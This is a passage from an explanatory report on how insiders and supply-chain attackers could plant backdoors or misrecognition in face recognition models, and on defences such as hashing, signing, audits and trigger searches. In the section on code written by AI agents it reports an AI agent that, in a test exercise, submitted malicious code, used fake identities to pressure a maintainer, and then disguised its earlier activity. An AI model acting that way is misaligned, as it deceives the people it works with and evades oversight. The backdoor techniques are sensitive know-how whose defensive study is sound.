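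Choosing the weights automatically helped only a little. In a test on two-digit numbers with two hidden tasks, ordinary accuracy was 96.0% with automatic weights and 94.5% with equal fixed ones. The paper's text reports a gain of at least 3%, which its table doesn't support. With fixed weights, the network also learned both hidden tasks with over 93% accuracy, so an attacker might not need the more elaborate method.

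The experiment closest to face recognition started with a network that counts the faces in a photograph and outputs "1", "2", "3", "4" or "5 or more". A shop might use one to count visitors without identifying them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose four people and trained the network so that, whenever one particular pixel was dark, the same five outputs served as a code for who was present.

| | Clean network | Backdoored network |
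|---|---|---|
| Counting faces correctly | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| Identifying the four people when the trigger is present | 4% | 62% |

An anonymous counter had become a crude face recogniser, and anyone who knew the code could read the identities from the published counts. The clean network's 4% makes the improvement look larger than it is, because that network was counting people, not identifying them. Guessing evenly among five outputs would be right about 20% of the time. The training and test photographs also showed the same four people, each with over 90 pictures.

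Despite its name, the attack is not completely blind, because the code has to identify the person in each training picture. It can do so from information stored with the picture or by running its own recogniser. The trigger also requires someone to alter the image file after the picture is taken.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not attack an open-set embedding network, but Voth and colleagues' results with a modified loss suggest that an insider with access to the loss code could plant a trigger in one. A trigger that matches ordinary enrolled people would probably be much harder to create, given Le Roux and colleagues' failed attempts.

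The malicious code remains in the repository, where Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say inspection can find it, so code review and signing matter. Automated tests were little help at the time. In three popular code libraries they examined, the tests checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. The extra calculations also slow training and use more memory, but a team would notice only if it knew the normal figures.

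### The order of the photographs

An insider might control only the software that feeds pictures into training, and not the pictures or the loss. Developers normally shuffle the training set at random and rarely check that this happened. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who chooses the order instead gains some control over the trained model.

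The order matters because each batch changes the weights before the next one arrives. Take a network with a single weight, starting at 0. Batch A moves the weight halfway to +1, and batch B moves it halfway to −1:

A, then B: 0 → 0.5 → −0.25

B, then A: 0 → −0.5 → 0.25

The same two batches can leave the weight on opposite sides of zero, depending on their order. With random shuffling, such effects mostly cancel over thousands of batches, but an attacker can choose an order that makes them add up.

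The crudest use is sabotage. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, changing only the order of the batches lowered accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. When Shumailov and colleagues also moved pictures from one batch to another, accuracy soon fell to about the level of guessing. On news articles, changing the order of the batches had no clear effect. A developer would notice a network that had learned nothing, so this kind of sabotage mainly wastes the company's time.

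Researchers also planted backdoors using only genuine pictures with correct labels. The attacker works out how the weights would change if a batch contained pictures with a trigger, then looks for genuine pictures that would produce nearly the same change. The network learns to respond to the trigger even though it appears in none of the training pictures. The attack does more than reorder the data, because it may use some pictures repeatedly and leave others out.

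The next table shows how often a large, flag-like trigger produced the attacker's chosen label on CIFAR-10. Guessing would give about 10%, and ordinary poisoned pictures gave over 99%.

| Pictures per batch | Attacker can read the network during training | Attacker uses a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| 64 | 77.1% | 48.8% |
| 128 | 69.5% | 68.1% |

The paper's summary compares 91% with 68%, but these figures come from different batch sizes. The results also varied by target category, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 percentage points. A second trigger, made of nine white lines, never averaged more than 34%.

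Shumailov and colleagues expect the attack to work better on larger datasets, which offer more pictures to choose from. They did not test it on faces, and open-set recognition differs enough from sorting pictures into ten categories that it is hard to say whether the attack would work on face recognition.

### Editing the finished weights

An insider who can replace the finished network can attack more precisely. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) made face networks fail on chosen people without retraining or a trigger. One version stops two photographs of the same person from matching, and the other makes photographs of two different people match. The insider needs the weights and some photographs of the people concerned, but no other training data and no knowledge of who will enrol.

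Both versions change only the last layer, which usually just multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights to produce the embedding. Zehavi and colleagues multiply that matrix by a second matrix that removes a single direction from every embedding.

Three numbers per face are enough to show how splitting works. Suppose all photographs of one person point roughly along the third direction, and two of them have the embeddings (0.3, 0.1, 0.95) and (−0.1, 0.3, 0.95). Their similarity is about 0.90. If the edit sets the third number to zero, what remains is (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.3), and

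0.3 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0

Everything the two photographs had in common lay in the removed direction, so their similarity is now 0, far below the office door's threshold of 0.40.

Other people hardly notice, because a typical embedding has little in any one direction. For two embeddings that have equal amounts in the removed direction, the new similarity S′ depends on the old similarity S and on c, the share of their squared length that remains:

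1 − S′ = (1 − S) / c

In the example, c is about 0.10. For a random embedding with 512 numbers, c averages 511/512, so a pair that scored 0.8000 now scores about 0.7996.

The edit merges two people by removing the direction in which they differ. If one is centred on (1, 0, 0) and the other on (0, 1, 0), their difference is (1, −1, 0). Removing that direction moves both centres to (0.5, 0.5, 0) and raises their similarity from 0 to 1. But c is now one half, so each person's own photographs spread out, and two photographs of the same person that scored 0.80 now score 0.60. Zehavi and colleagues added a stretch along the shared direction to counter this spread, but it only partly does so.

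They tested two sets of FaceNet weights, trained on different photo collections. They also used two test sets, Labeled Faces in the Wild and SLLFW, to choose the match threshold. SLLFW pairs up people who look alike, so it leads to a stricter threshold.

| Training photographs | Test set behind the threshold | Split pairs that failed to match | Merged pairs that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 97.4% | 94.8% |
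| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 99.5% | 77.5% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 97.7% | 89.7% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 99.5% | 67.5% |

Accuracy on other people never fell by more than 0.19 percentage points. Dumford and Scheirer's earlier attack, from 2020, searched for suitable weight changes and had an average success rate of about 37%, according to Zehavi and colleagues.

The two people did not have to look alike. After one edit, photographs of Morgan Freeman matched photographs of Scarlett Johansson 98.5% of the time. Several edits could also be made to the same network. With ten celebrities split at once, photographs of the same celebrity still failed to match in at least 96.4% of pairs, and accuracy on other people fell from 99.35% to 98.87%.

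A stricter threshold makes merging harder but splitting even more reliable. Merging might therefore work less well at a secure door with a strict threshold. Splitting is more useful against a watchlist than at a door, because a wanted person would not report the recognition failure as an employee would.

A clerk or guard would see nothing odd, since the people involved look like themselves. An ordinary accuracy test would also miss the change unless it included those people. The simple version of the edit lowers the rank of the last weight matrix by one, which a short calculation can reveal. Zehavi and colleagues also describe a version that passes this check, so passing it doesn't prove that the weights are unedited. Comparing the file with an approved copy would show a change, unless the team had approved the edited file.

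All these results come from tests of one type of network on existing photographs. Zehavi and colleagues did not test the edits with a live camera or a complete system.

### Thresholds and enrolled faces

An administrator can cause a false match without knowing any machine learning. Lowering the office door's match threshold far enough admits the stranger, but it also admits everybody else who scores as high. Officers running a police search would soon notice the extra false candidates, but employees using a door would get in as easily as before, so nobody would have a reason to complain.

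Raising the match threshold is a poor way to hide one person, because even at 0.90, more than nine in ten of the National Physical Laboratory's searches for people in the gallery still found them. An attacker could also lower the liveness threshold, which lets more printed photographs through.

Changing the enrolled faces is much more precise. The employee's record holds the embedding (1, 0), and the stranger's photograph gives (0.28, 0.96). Suppose an administrator adds the stranger's embedding to the employee's record as a second entry. The next day the light is different and the stranger's face gives (−0.28, 0.96). The system compares it with both entries:

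first entry: 1 × (−0.28) + 0 × 0.96 = −0.28

second entry: 0.28 × (−0.28) + 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.84

The second score is well above 0.40, so the door opens and the log shows the employee's name. The employee can still get in using the first entry. The threshold and the network haven't changed, and the network correctly recognised that two photographs showed the same person.

Conversely, if someone deletes a person's watchlist entry, the system has nothing to compare that person's face with, even if the cameras capture it clearly. A false entry can also keep working after the company replaces the model. If the database keeps the original photographs, the company will turn the stranger's picture into a new embedding when it installs the new model, whereas a perturbation tuned to the old model may stop working.

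Researchers seem to have published few experiments on tampering with thresholds or enrolled faces, perhaps because the outcome is predictable. An audit can find the altered setting or record if someone knows what it should be.

### What cryptography says about audits

An auditor can find an altered threshold by looking up a single number, but a network has millions of weights, and nobody knows what any of them should be. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a customer could be sure that a network from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. They proved two main results, both under cryptographic assumptions. They use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe what the auditor can see, not what the attacker can see.

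The black-box theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, any training procedure has a backdoored version whose networks an auditor cannot tell apart from clean ones by submitting inputs and reading outputs. The attacker holds a secret key and can use it to change a backdoored network's answer to almost any input by altering that input slightly. Without that key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the clean and backdoored networks disagree.

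The white-box theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption that newer encryption methods also rely on. For a learning method called random Fourier features, an attacker can then plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for a network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

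Passing a set of tests therefore can't prove that a network is clean. Testing more photographs doesn't solve the problem, and neither does a better search for triggers if the auditor can only query the system. A certificate that the network resists adversarial perturbations is open to the same doubt, because a backdoored network can be indistinguishable from a robust one.

The theorems prove that some undetectable backdoors exist, but an insider may well plant one that is easier to detect. The white-box result covers only simple networks that start with a layer of random features and don't train that layer, while face recognition networks are deep and train all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave deep, fully trained networks as an open question. They don't try to hide the black-box backdoor from someone who reads the model, so a company that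 has the weights can examine them as well as query the model.

The attacker's changes are also numerically exact, so they suit an injected file better than a face in front of a camera, where noise and alignment alter every pixel.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rewritten so that further training with gradients has no effect on it, so a customer couldn't use such training to remove a backdoor. However, a developer would probably become suspicious of a network that didn't learn anything, which makes this a weaker threat in practice than it sounds.

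Auditors can also look at records instead of the network, checking who changed a file or repeating the training and comparing the results. But the attacker in the white-box theorem runs the correct program on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers, so proof that the training ran as specified would be incomplete without proof of where those numbers came from. Shumailov and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their work on shuffling.

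An insider who can only add poisoned pictures can't count on this kind of protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the network only through the labels of training examples. Because the network has to learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the network, and the backdoor doesn't work.

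Kaneko's experiments on four language models agreed with the proof, but he did not test face networks. The proof also assumes that the defender already has examples with and without the trigger, which a company usually lacks before an attack and can't get by reading the weights. It covers reconstructing the attacker's rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

### What each kind of access allows

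An insider who has several kinds of access can combine them.

| Access | Possible change | Knowledge needed | Trace left | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read stored weights | None to the system; the insider tunes a picture or a worn object elsewhere | How the system prepares images; photographs of the target | A download, if the company records them | Large gaps between white-box and transfer success on faces, as in *FACESEC* |
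| Add or relabel training pictures | A backdoor with a trigger | The task; some control over names | The pictures and labels | Tests on faces by Chen and colleagues and by Le Roux and colleagues |
| Change training code | A hidden second task | The task and the general kind of data | The altered code; slower training | A face counter that identified four people, by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov |
| Control the order of training data | Sabotage, or a backdoor | A substitute network, or the real one during training | Batches that aren't random, if anyone records them | Tests on small pictures and news articles by Shumailov and colleagues; none on faces |
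| Replace finished weights | One person split, or two merged | The weights; photographs of the chosen people | A file that differs from the approved one | Tests on FaceNet by Zehavi and colleagues |
| Control all of training, including random numbers | A backdoor that no efficient test can find | Cryptography; a secret key | Perhaps none in the network itself | A proof for simple networks by Goldwasser and colleagues |
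| Change the match threshold | More false matches or more missed ones, for everybody | The current setting | The new setting; a different number of matches | The National Physical Laboratory's measurements at several thresholds |
| Change enrolled faces | One chosen person admitted or forgotten | A photograph or embedding | The added, altered or missing record | Few experiments; the result follows from how matching works |

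## Recorded cases of insider and supply-chain tampering, 2022 to 2026

As of late 2026, no company, court or government agency appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone planted a backdoor in a face recognition model in real use. Researchers built all the known examples for study.

Such tampering may still have happened without being reported. An edit like Zehavi and colleagues', which hardly changes accuracy on other people, could go unnoticed in a product for years. Companies also have little reason to announce that an employee tampered with their models, and two well-documented cases of insiders damaging AI projects were slow to become public. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern in August 2024 but gave a public explanation only after rumours spread in October. An engineer at another company in Beijing deleted a different department's models in September 2024, and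 prosecutors publicised the case almost two years later.

Neither case involved face recognition, and neither person seems to have wanted a model that secretly gave wrong answers. Most of the recorded cases involved sabotage or the theft of something such as data or computing power. A planted recognition error is closer to hidden access, in which someone leaves a change that keeps working in secret until they need it.

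### Copied pictures at airport checkpoints

The closest recorded case from a deployed face recognition system involves the machines that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses to check identities at American airports. Each machine scans a traveller's licence or passport and compares the photograph on it with a live picture. Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* describes a September 2026 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The audit found that a vendor could copy licence and passport images from the machines during repairs or upgrades without TSA's knowledge. TSA didn't track when this happened and couldn't verify that the vendor had properly deleted the copies.

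The inspector general called this a "significant weakness" but did not report that anyone had misused the pictures. The finding is about copying, and the public summary mentions no change to the face matcher. But the vendor was upgrading the equipment, so it presumably could have altered software too. The agency didn't know about the copying, so it might not have noticed an alteration either.

A second audit two weeks later examined TSA's computer accounts in general. According to Biometric Update's *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion*, TSA had given some privileged accounts inappropriate permissions and had left some former employees' accounts active for too long. The two audits document opportunities for tampering but no incident, and neither shows that these accounts gave access to the checkpoint machines or that an intruder used them.

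### The ByteDance intern

Tian Keyu had been an intern at ByteDance for three years, according to *挑战李飞飞*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. ByteDance accused him of writing and altering code in June and July 2024 to disrupt the training of one of his team's research projects. In an internal notice, the company gave his motive as unhappiness with how the team allocated resources.

A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, states that training results swung between good and bad, and that the engineers who investigated couldn't find the cause. A ByteDance source said that Tian denied responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police about slander.

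Online rumours mentioned more than 8,000 processors and losses of over ten million dollars. ByteDance called this a serious exaggeration and said that the interference had affected only a research project, not its live services or its large models. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), however, describes the alleged target as the infrastructure for training large language models.

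ByteDance sued a former intern in Beijing in November 2024, alleging code tampering. It demanded 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*.

In October 2026, Bloomberg reported on a court ruling it had reviewed. According to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's, the court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of the damages claimed, and to forfeit all his wages. By then he had raised nearly $30 million for his own company.

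Tian's account is milder than ByteDance's allegation that he altered code so that training gave erratic results. He told an interviewer that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and admitted that this was wrong. The ruling, as reported, rests on breach of contract, so it doesn't settle which account is right.

This was sabotage on either account. If the report about the symptoms is correct, the engineers knew that something was wrong and still couldn't find the cause. This suggests that a subtler change, such as a backdoor, would be hard to trace, because whoever planted it would try to avoid causing noticeable symptoms.

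### An old password and 89 terabytes

星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) recounts what prosecutors describe as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, in which an engineer surnamed Wang went to prison. Wang worked in a department that made short AI dramas. In July and August 2024, the company told staff three times to move their files to a new group of servers, after which the department would lose the right to use the old ones. Wang acknowledged the messages.

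On 3 September, he logged in to the old servers with his password, which still worked. He found nothing left from his own department, so he used full administrator rights to delete the files of the AI games department and went home. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later and stopped the deletion. By then, the company had lost 89 terabytes, including training material and models it had built to generate 3D objects from text.

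Wang claimed he thought the files were no longer needed. Prosecutors found messages in which he had promised to let an outside acquaintance run a model on the company's machines, and concluded that he was clearing space for it. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, and he lost his appeal.

The deletion was a means of stealing computing power. It stopped the training systems from working, so it could not go unnoticed for long, but it still ran overnight before anyone noticed. It began with access that Wang was no longer supposed to have.

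Ordinary leaks seem to be more common than either kind of damage. IT之家's *字节跳动通报 2026 年二季度内部违规案例* (2026) summarises a disciplinary notice in which ByteDance said it had dismissed 114 employees in one quarter, referred eight of them to the judicial authorities and sued six. The reported misconduct included passing confidential information to competitors, saving confidential documents to a personal account and backing up an internal code repository without permission. The summary mentions no tampering with models, but companies choose what to put in such notices and can list only misconduct they have caught.

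### Attacks through shared software

An outsider can get similar access by compromising software that a company's engineers install. Between 2022 and 2024, attackers compromised PyTorch, a library that many developers use to train neural networks, including face recognisers; Ultralytics' popular object-detection software, which developers can adapt to find faces; and XZ Utils, a file-compression tool found on most Linux computers.

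| | PyTorch test builds, December 2022 | XZ Utils, early 2024 | Ultralytics, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | An outsider registered a package under the same name as one that PyTorch needed | A volunteer earned a maintainer's rights over about two years | An outsider exploited the project's automated release process |
| Change | Users' computers installed the impostor, which could copy keys and files | Hidden code let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected computers | Published packages used customers' computers to mine cryptocurrency |
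| Discovery | PyTorch's maintainers identified it after about five days | A Microsoft engineer investigated logins that took half a second too long | A user noticed that the package differed from the public code |
| Aftermath | The maintainers renamed the package and warned users | Linux distributors withdrew two versions; nobody has publicly identified the volunteer | The project withdrew the packages, but the attackers published two more days later |
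| Kind | Theft | Hidden access | Theft of computing power |

None of these attacks changed a model's answers, but the PyTorch and Ultralytics attackers ran their code on the kind of computer where engineers keep training code and weights. Someone with an engineer's stolen keys might be able to change anything that engineer can.

Of these cases, XZ Utils is the closest to a planted recognition error. The change had no visible effect for ordinary users and responded only to the person with the key. It would have reached a huge number of computers if the affected versions had spread beyond mostly experimental releases. The contributor who made it had spent years doing useful work to gain trust, while other accounts, possibly run by the same people, pressed the volunteer who led the project to share control.

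The backdoor was discovered because it slowed logins. A weight edit like Zehavi and colleagues' would not be detectable this way, since the edited network performs the same number of calculations as before.

Attackers have continued to target software maintainers. Biometric Update's *North Korean hackers steal faces for crypto fraud and cyberattacks* describes an operation the FBI calls FaceStealer. The hackers invite someone to a fake video meeting, play stolen recordings of a person the victim knows, and claim that the victim's microphone needs a software update. The "update" installs malware, and the hackers record the victim's face during the meeting to use against the next target.

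The FBI says the hackers have stolen more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months and have begun to target maintainers of widely used open-source software. Hijacking a maintainer's account could give them much the same power as the XZ contributor had, without two years of work. The article doesn't name any software they altered this way.

### Code written by AI agents

AI agents now write much of the code at some large laboratories, and they can also submit changes to other people's projects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude models had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described in its *Incident Report* a hacking exercise it had run 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 of them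 by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. According to SC Media, one person who suspected the code ran it in an isolated environment, used Claude to help assess it, and concluded that it was malicious. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by the intended route. AISI also can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident shows that an agent can attempt something like the XZ attack, but not how often one would do so in ordinary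 use.

### Would an insider bother with the model?

Few writers have asked directly how likely an insider is to alter a face recognition model, but existing arguments point both ways.

Apruzzese and colleagues' claim that attackers choose the easiest method should also apply to insiders. An administrator who can add a stranger's embedding to an employee's record doesn't need a backdoor to let the stranger in. Biometric Update's *New spying threats force rethink of biometric identity checks* notes that a scanner can compare a face with the stored one but can't establish that the stored identity was genuine. The article discusses a warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that Chinese intelligence officers pose as recruiters to cultivate people with access to sensitive information. The officers could simply ask an insider recruited this way for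 documents.

The recorded cases mostly support the view that attackers have easier options than altering a model. Wang used an old password, and the ByteDance employees who leaked information used access that came with their jobs. The frauds against deployed face recognition also relied on purchased photographs, video and wigs. But some changes to a model also take little effort, which weakens this argument. Schneier (2023), in *Manipulating Weights in Face-Recognition AI Systems*, brought Zehavi and colleagues' edit to a wider security audience. The edit needs no retraining, so an engineer who can already replace the release file could make it quickly.

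The simpler methods also don't always have the same effect. Copying a database of faces gives the thief photographs, which might help with an injection attack, but it doesn't make the system accept anybody new. Adding a gallery entry works only if the system checks faces against a gallery of enrolled people. TSA's checkpoint machines compare a traveller with the photograph on their own document, so an insider has no enrolled record to alter. The simpler method there is to use a forged or fraudulently obtained document.

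The main reason to take planted weaknesses seriously is how many users they could affect. A false gallery entry affects one customer's database, but a weakness in a vendor's standard model, or in a published network like those Gu and colleagues had in mind, could affect everyone who installs it.

Some face recognition systems are large enough that a planted weakness could affect many people. TSA had more than 2,100 face-matching machines at over 250 airports by April 2025. Idemia says the platform it supplies to the US State Department for passport and visa checks holds more than 430 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *State Department biometric testing plans raise privacy questions as vendor lock-in persists*. A separate contractor validates that platform but depends on software licences from Idemia. Nobody has reported tampering in either the TSA or the State Department system.

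The State Department's plans also show how easily a test could miss an error aimed at one person. The department wants a test gallery of at least two million images from its operational records. If it picked two million of the 430 million faces at random, any particular person would have about a 0.5% chance of being included. A larger gallery would raise that chance, but a test would still have to compare two photographs of the affected person to reveal that they no longer match.

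A planted weakness might not outlast the insider's access. Gu and colleagues' sign detector kept its backdoor after being retrained for another task, so some backdoors can survive an update. But if the vendor trains a new network from scratch, an edit to the old weights is lost, while a false gallery entry survives if the database keeps the original photograph. To make the weakness return in each new model, an insider would have to change the training code or data, and those changes stay where colleagues may find them.

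## Protecting the training pipeline

Colleagues can find an insider's change to the training code or data only if they look for it and have records to check it against. If the company in the office-door example trains its own embedding network, it can stop some attacks at every step from collecting the first photographs to putting the lock into use, but no single step stops them all.

### Photographs and labels

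The team should record each photograph's source, who added it, and a hash of the file, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. The team can detect any picture that somebody swaps later, for example through an expired web domain, by comparing its hash with the one recorded when the team first checked the dataset. The team should also hash the labels, because an attacker may change only the name attached to a picture.

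A hash can't show that a picture was safe when it was added. If an employee adds poisoned pictures through the normal process, those pictures get valid hashes like all the others. A record of who added each picture helps more, because the team can later remove everything that one person or supplier contributed.

Le Roux and colleagues recommend large training sets with many people, and a cap on the number of pictures of each person. Their small patch worked at 500 poisoned pictures per million but failed at 100 per million. In a set of 5.8 million pictures, 100 per million is 580 pictures, so a cap of 500 would keep any single name below that rate. In a set of half a million, the same rate is only 50 pictures. CASIA-WebFace is about that size and averages nearly 50 pictures per person, so a cap of 50 would discard many legitimate pictures.

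The safe number also depends on the trigger, since Chen and colleagues' glasses worked at about 100 pictures per million. A cap also relies on the poisoned pictures sharing a name. Le Roux and colleagues' "master face" attack, which shuffled the names, failed, but all five networks still learned to match two people who both had the patch, in at least 99.9% of pairs. In a complete system, however, MobileFaceNet trained this way matched only 2.4% of such pairs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, a cap gives less protection than the experiment with poison rates suggests.

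### Code and libraries

Someone other than the author should review every change to the training code. Reviewers should look most closely at the code that computes the loss, where an insider could hide an objective, and the code that loads the photographs, where an insider could manipulate their order.

Automated tests can help if they check the value of the loss. For the photograph in the earlier ArcFace example, the loss should be about 0.24, and a hidden second loss would normally change that number. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that results on graphics processors vary with the hardware and random effects, so such tests need some tolerance.

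They also propose an automatic check during training. The training software keeps a graph of the calculations that lead to the loss so that it can compute gradients. A hidden objective has to run the network again on triggered pictures, which adds steps to the graph. An expert approves and signs the correct graph once, and the training program compares it with the actual graph at every batch. The check assumes that the insider can change only the loss code, not the approved graph. It would miss poisoned pictures in the dataset because they go through the ordinary calculations.

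The team should also pin its dependencies by specifying the exact version and hash of every outside library. An installer that checked hashes would have rejected the impostor package in the PyTorch attack. Pinning would not have helped a team that had pinned a backdoored version of XZ Utils.

### The training run

An automated job should train the network on isolated machines that the engineers can't log in to, using only approved code and data. It should record the code version, the hashes, the library versions and the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the pictures. If no single engineer can choose those random numbers, it becomes much harder to attack the network by manipulating the order of the pictures.

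A second job can then repeat the training on machines that other people run. If somebody edited the weights after the first run, as in Zehavi and colleagues' attack, the second run would produce a different network. But if a hidden loss in the approved code trains a backdoor into the network, both runs will produce the same network. Repeating the training therefore confirms which code and data produced the network, but not that they were safe.

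Two untampered runs may also differ slightly unless the team uses slower settings that fix the order of every calculation. A team that accepts small differences has to make sure it could still detect tampering.

### What a signature proves

When the release manager approves a network, a program computes the hash of the network's file and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the release system holds. Each door has the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. The door loads a network only if its signature passes the check.

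A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, which stops an engineer from swapping the file or editing its last layer after approval. But the signing program doesn't test how the network responds to faces, so it will also sign a backdoored network. If an insider changed the network before approval, the signature proves only that the company approved the changed version.

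The company can also sign a list of the code, data and training job behind each release. If it later discovers a poisoned dataset, it can use these lists to find every affected network. Doors should then reject the withdrawn versions, whose signatures are still valid.

The signature doesn't protect the network once a computer has loaded it into memory. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe attacks that change weights in memory, including one that plants a backdoor by flipping a single bit. They consider filters on training data effective against many patch attacks, but say that defending against tampered weights requires provenance records, audits of stored models and hardware integrity checks.

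### Thresholds, enrolment and logs

The people who train the network should not control the match threshold or the enrolled faces. A second administrator can approve each change to a threshold. The software can do some of the checking for enrolment by requiring each new entry to score at least 0.40 against the same person's existing entries. This rule would have rejected the stranger's embedding in the earlier example, which scored 0.28 against the employee's.

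Huang designed AdvFaceGAN's pictures to pass that kind of check, so enrolment staff should also take the photograph themselves. This helps against backdoors too, because a clerk who asks people to take off glasses, masks and stickers would stop an accomplice from enrolling with most wearable triggers.

An insider who can edit the logs can hide any of these changes. Each system should send its log entries immediately to storage that its own engineers and administrators can't alter. If every entry includes the hash of the one before it, deleting or rewriting an old entry leaves a hash that doesn't match. Logs also help when nobody knows what went wrong, as reportedly happened at ByteDance. If they record exactly which code each run used, a team can repeat old runs until it finds the change that caused the fault.

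### Searching a network for a backdoor

A team that receives a finished network from a supplier may have none of these records, and then it has to examine the network itself. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label t, it looks for a pattern p and a mask m that turn any picture x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The mask sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The search chooses m and p to minimise

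L(f(x′), t) + λ · Σ m

where L is the loss for the label t and λ sets how much a large mask counts against the result. A large enough patch can push almost any network towards any label, so the size is what matters. If most labels need a patch that covers 20% of the picture and one needs only 2%, that label probably has a backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested Neural Cleanse against an attacker who knew about it. They added a term to the training loss that made the network resist the small patches Neural Cleanse searches for. On a classifier of ordinary photographs, Neural Cleanse then found a larger patch in the backdoored network than in a clean one. The real trigger still worked 99.94% of the time, and accuracy on images without the trigger fell by 0.9 percentage points.

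Other methods look for outliers in a network's activations, the numbers that its inner layers produce for each picture. Activation clustering splits the pictures under each name into groups based on their activations. Spectral signatures finds the main direction in which the activations vary and scores each picture by how far it lies from the average in that direction. Suppose four real photographs of an employee each give (1, 0), and a photograph of a stranger in glasses, labeled with the employee's name, gives (0, 1). The average is (0.8, 0.2). The squared distance from it is 0.08 for each real photograph and 1.28 for the poisoned one.

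This works only while most of the pictures under the name are genuine. In their main experiments, Le Roux and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set, which would be 290,000 pictures in a set of 5.8 million. If all of those were under one name, the genuine photographs would be the outliers, but simply counting the pictures under each name would reveal the problem.

A third approach compares whole networks. MNTD, a method from 2021, trains many clean and backdoored networks and then trains a classifier to tell them apart by their outputs on the same inputs. For face recognition, that would mean training many networks on very large photo collections.

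### Why open-set networks are harder to search

Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues compared ten earlier backdoor detection methods and found no record of any being tested on open-set recognition (*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification*, 2024).

Neural Cleanse requires a list of labels to test, and a finished embedding network doesn't have one. A team that kept the layer of class centres from training could test the identities in it, but a large training set can have 85,000. If the backdoor works only for one particular impostor and one particular victim, there are about 7.2 billion ordered pairs to test. In an all-to-one attack, the accomplice may not be in the training set at all, so the team would have to search for a region of embeddings instead of an identity.

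The team could look for a small pattern that makes different people match each other. But FIBA's patterns also do this to clean networks, so the team would need to know how large such a pattern normally is.

Outlier detection needs the training pictures, which a customer who buys a finished network rarely has. The antispoofer is easier to defend because it has only two labels, "live" and "spoof", so Le Roux and colleagues recommend existing classifier defences for it.

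### Removing the names that a network learns first

For the embedding network, Le Roux and colleagues propose Early Identity Pruning. They noticed that a network training from scratch usually learns a poisoned identity faster than ordinary people, probably because a patch is simpler to recognise than a face. The defence works as follows:

1. During training, count how often the network predicts each name correctly.
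2. After 500 batches, remove the name with the best score from the training set.
3. Reset the counts and repeat every 500 batches until ten names are gone.

The printed algorithm selects the name with the lowest accuracy, but the description makes sense only if it selects the one with the highest, so this is probably a misprint.

On all five networks, the defence removed the poisoned name early, and the trigger no longer worked at all after 3,000 batches. The finished networks performed about as well as normally trained ones. The defence removed nine honest people along with the poisoned name, which matters little in a set of thousands.

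The defence assumes that the poisoned pictures share one name, so it might not stop a backdoor planted with shuffled names. It also assumes that the network is trained from scratch. A team that starts from a pretrained network would see high scores for many ordinary people from the beginning, so the poisoned name might not stand out. Le Roux and colleagues trained the backdoored networks in their main experiments this way, starting from clean networks.

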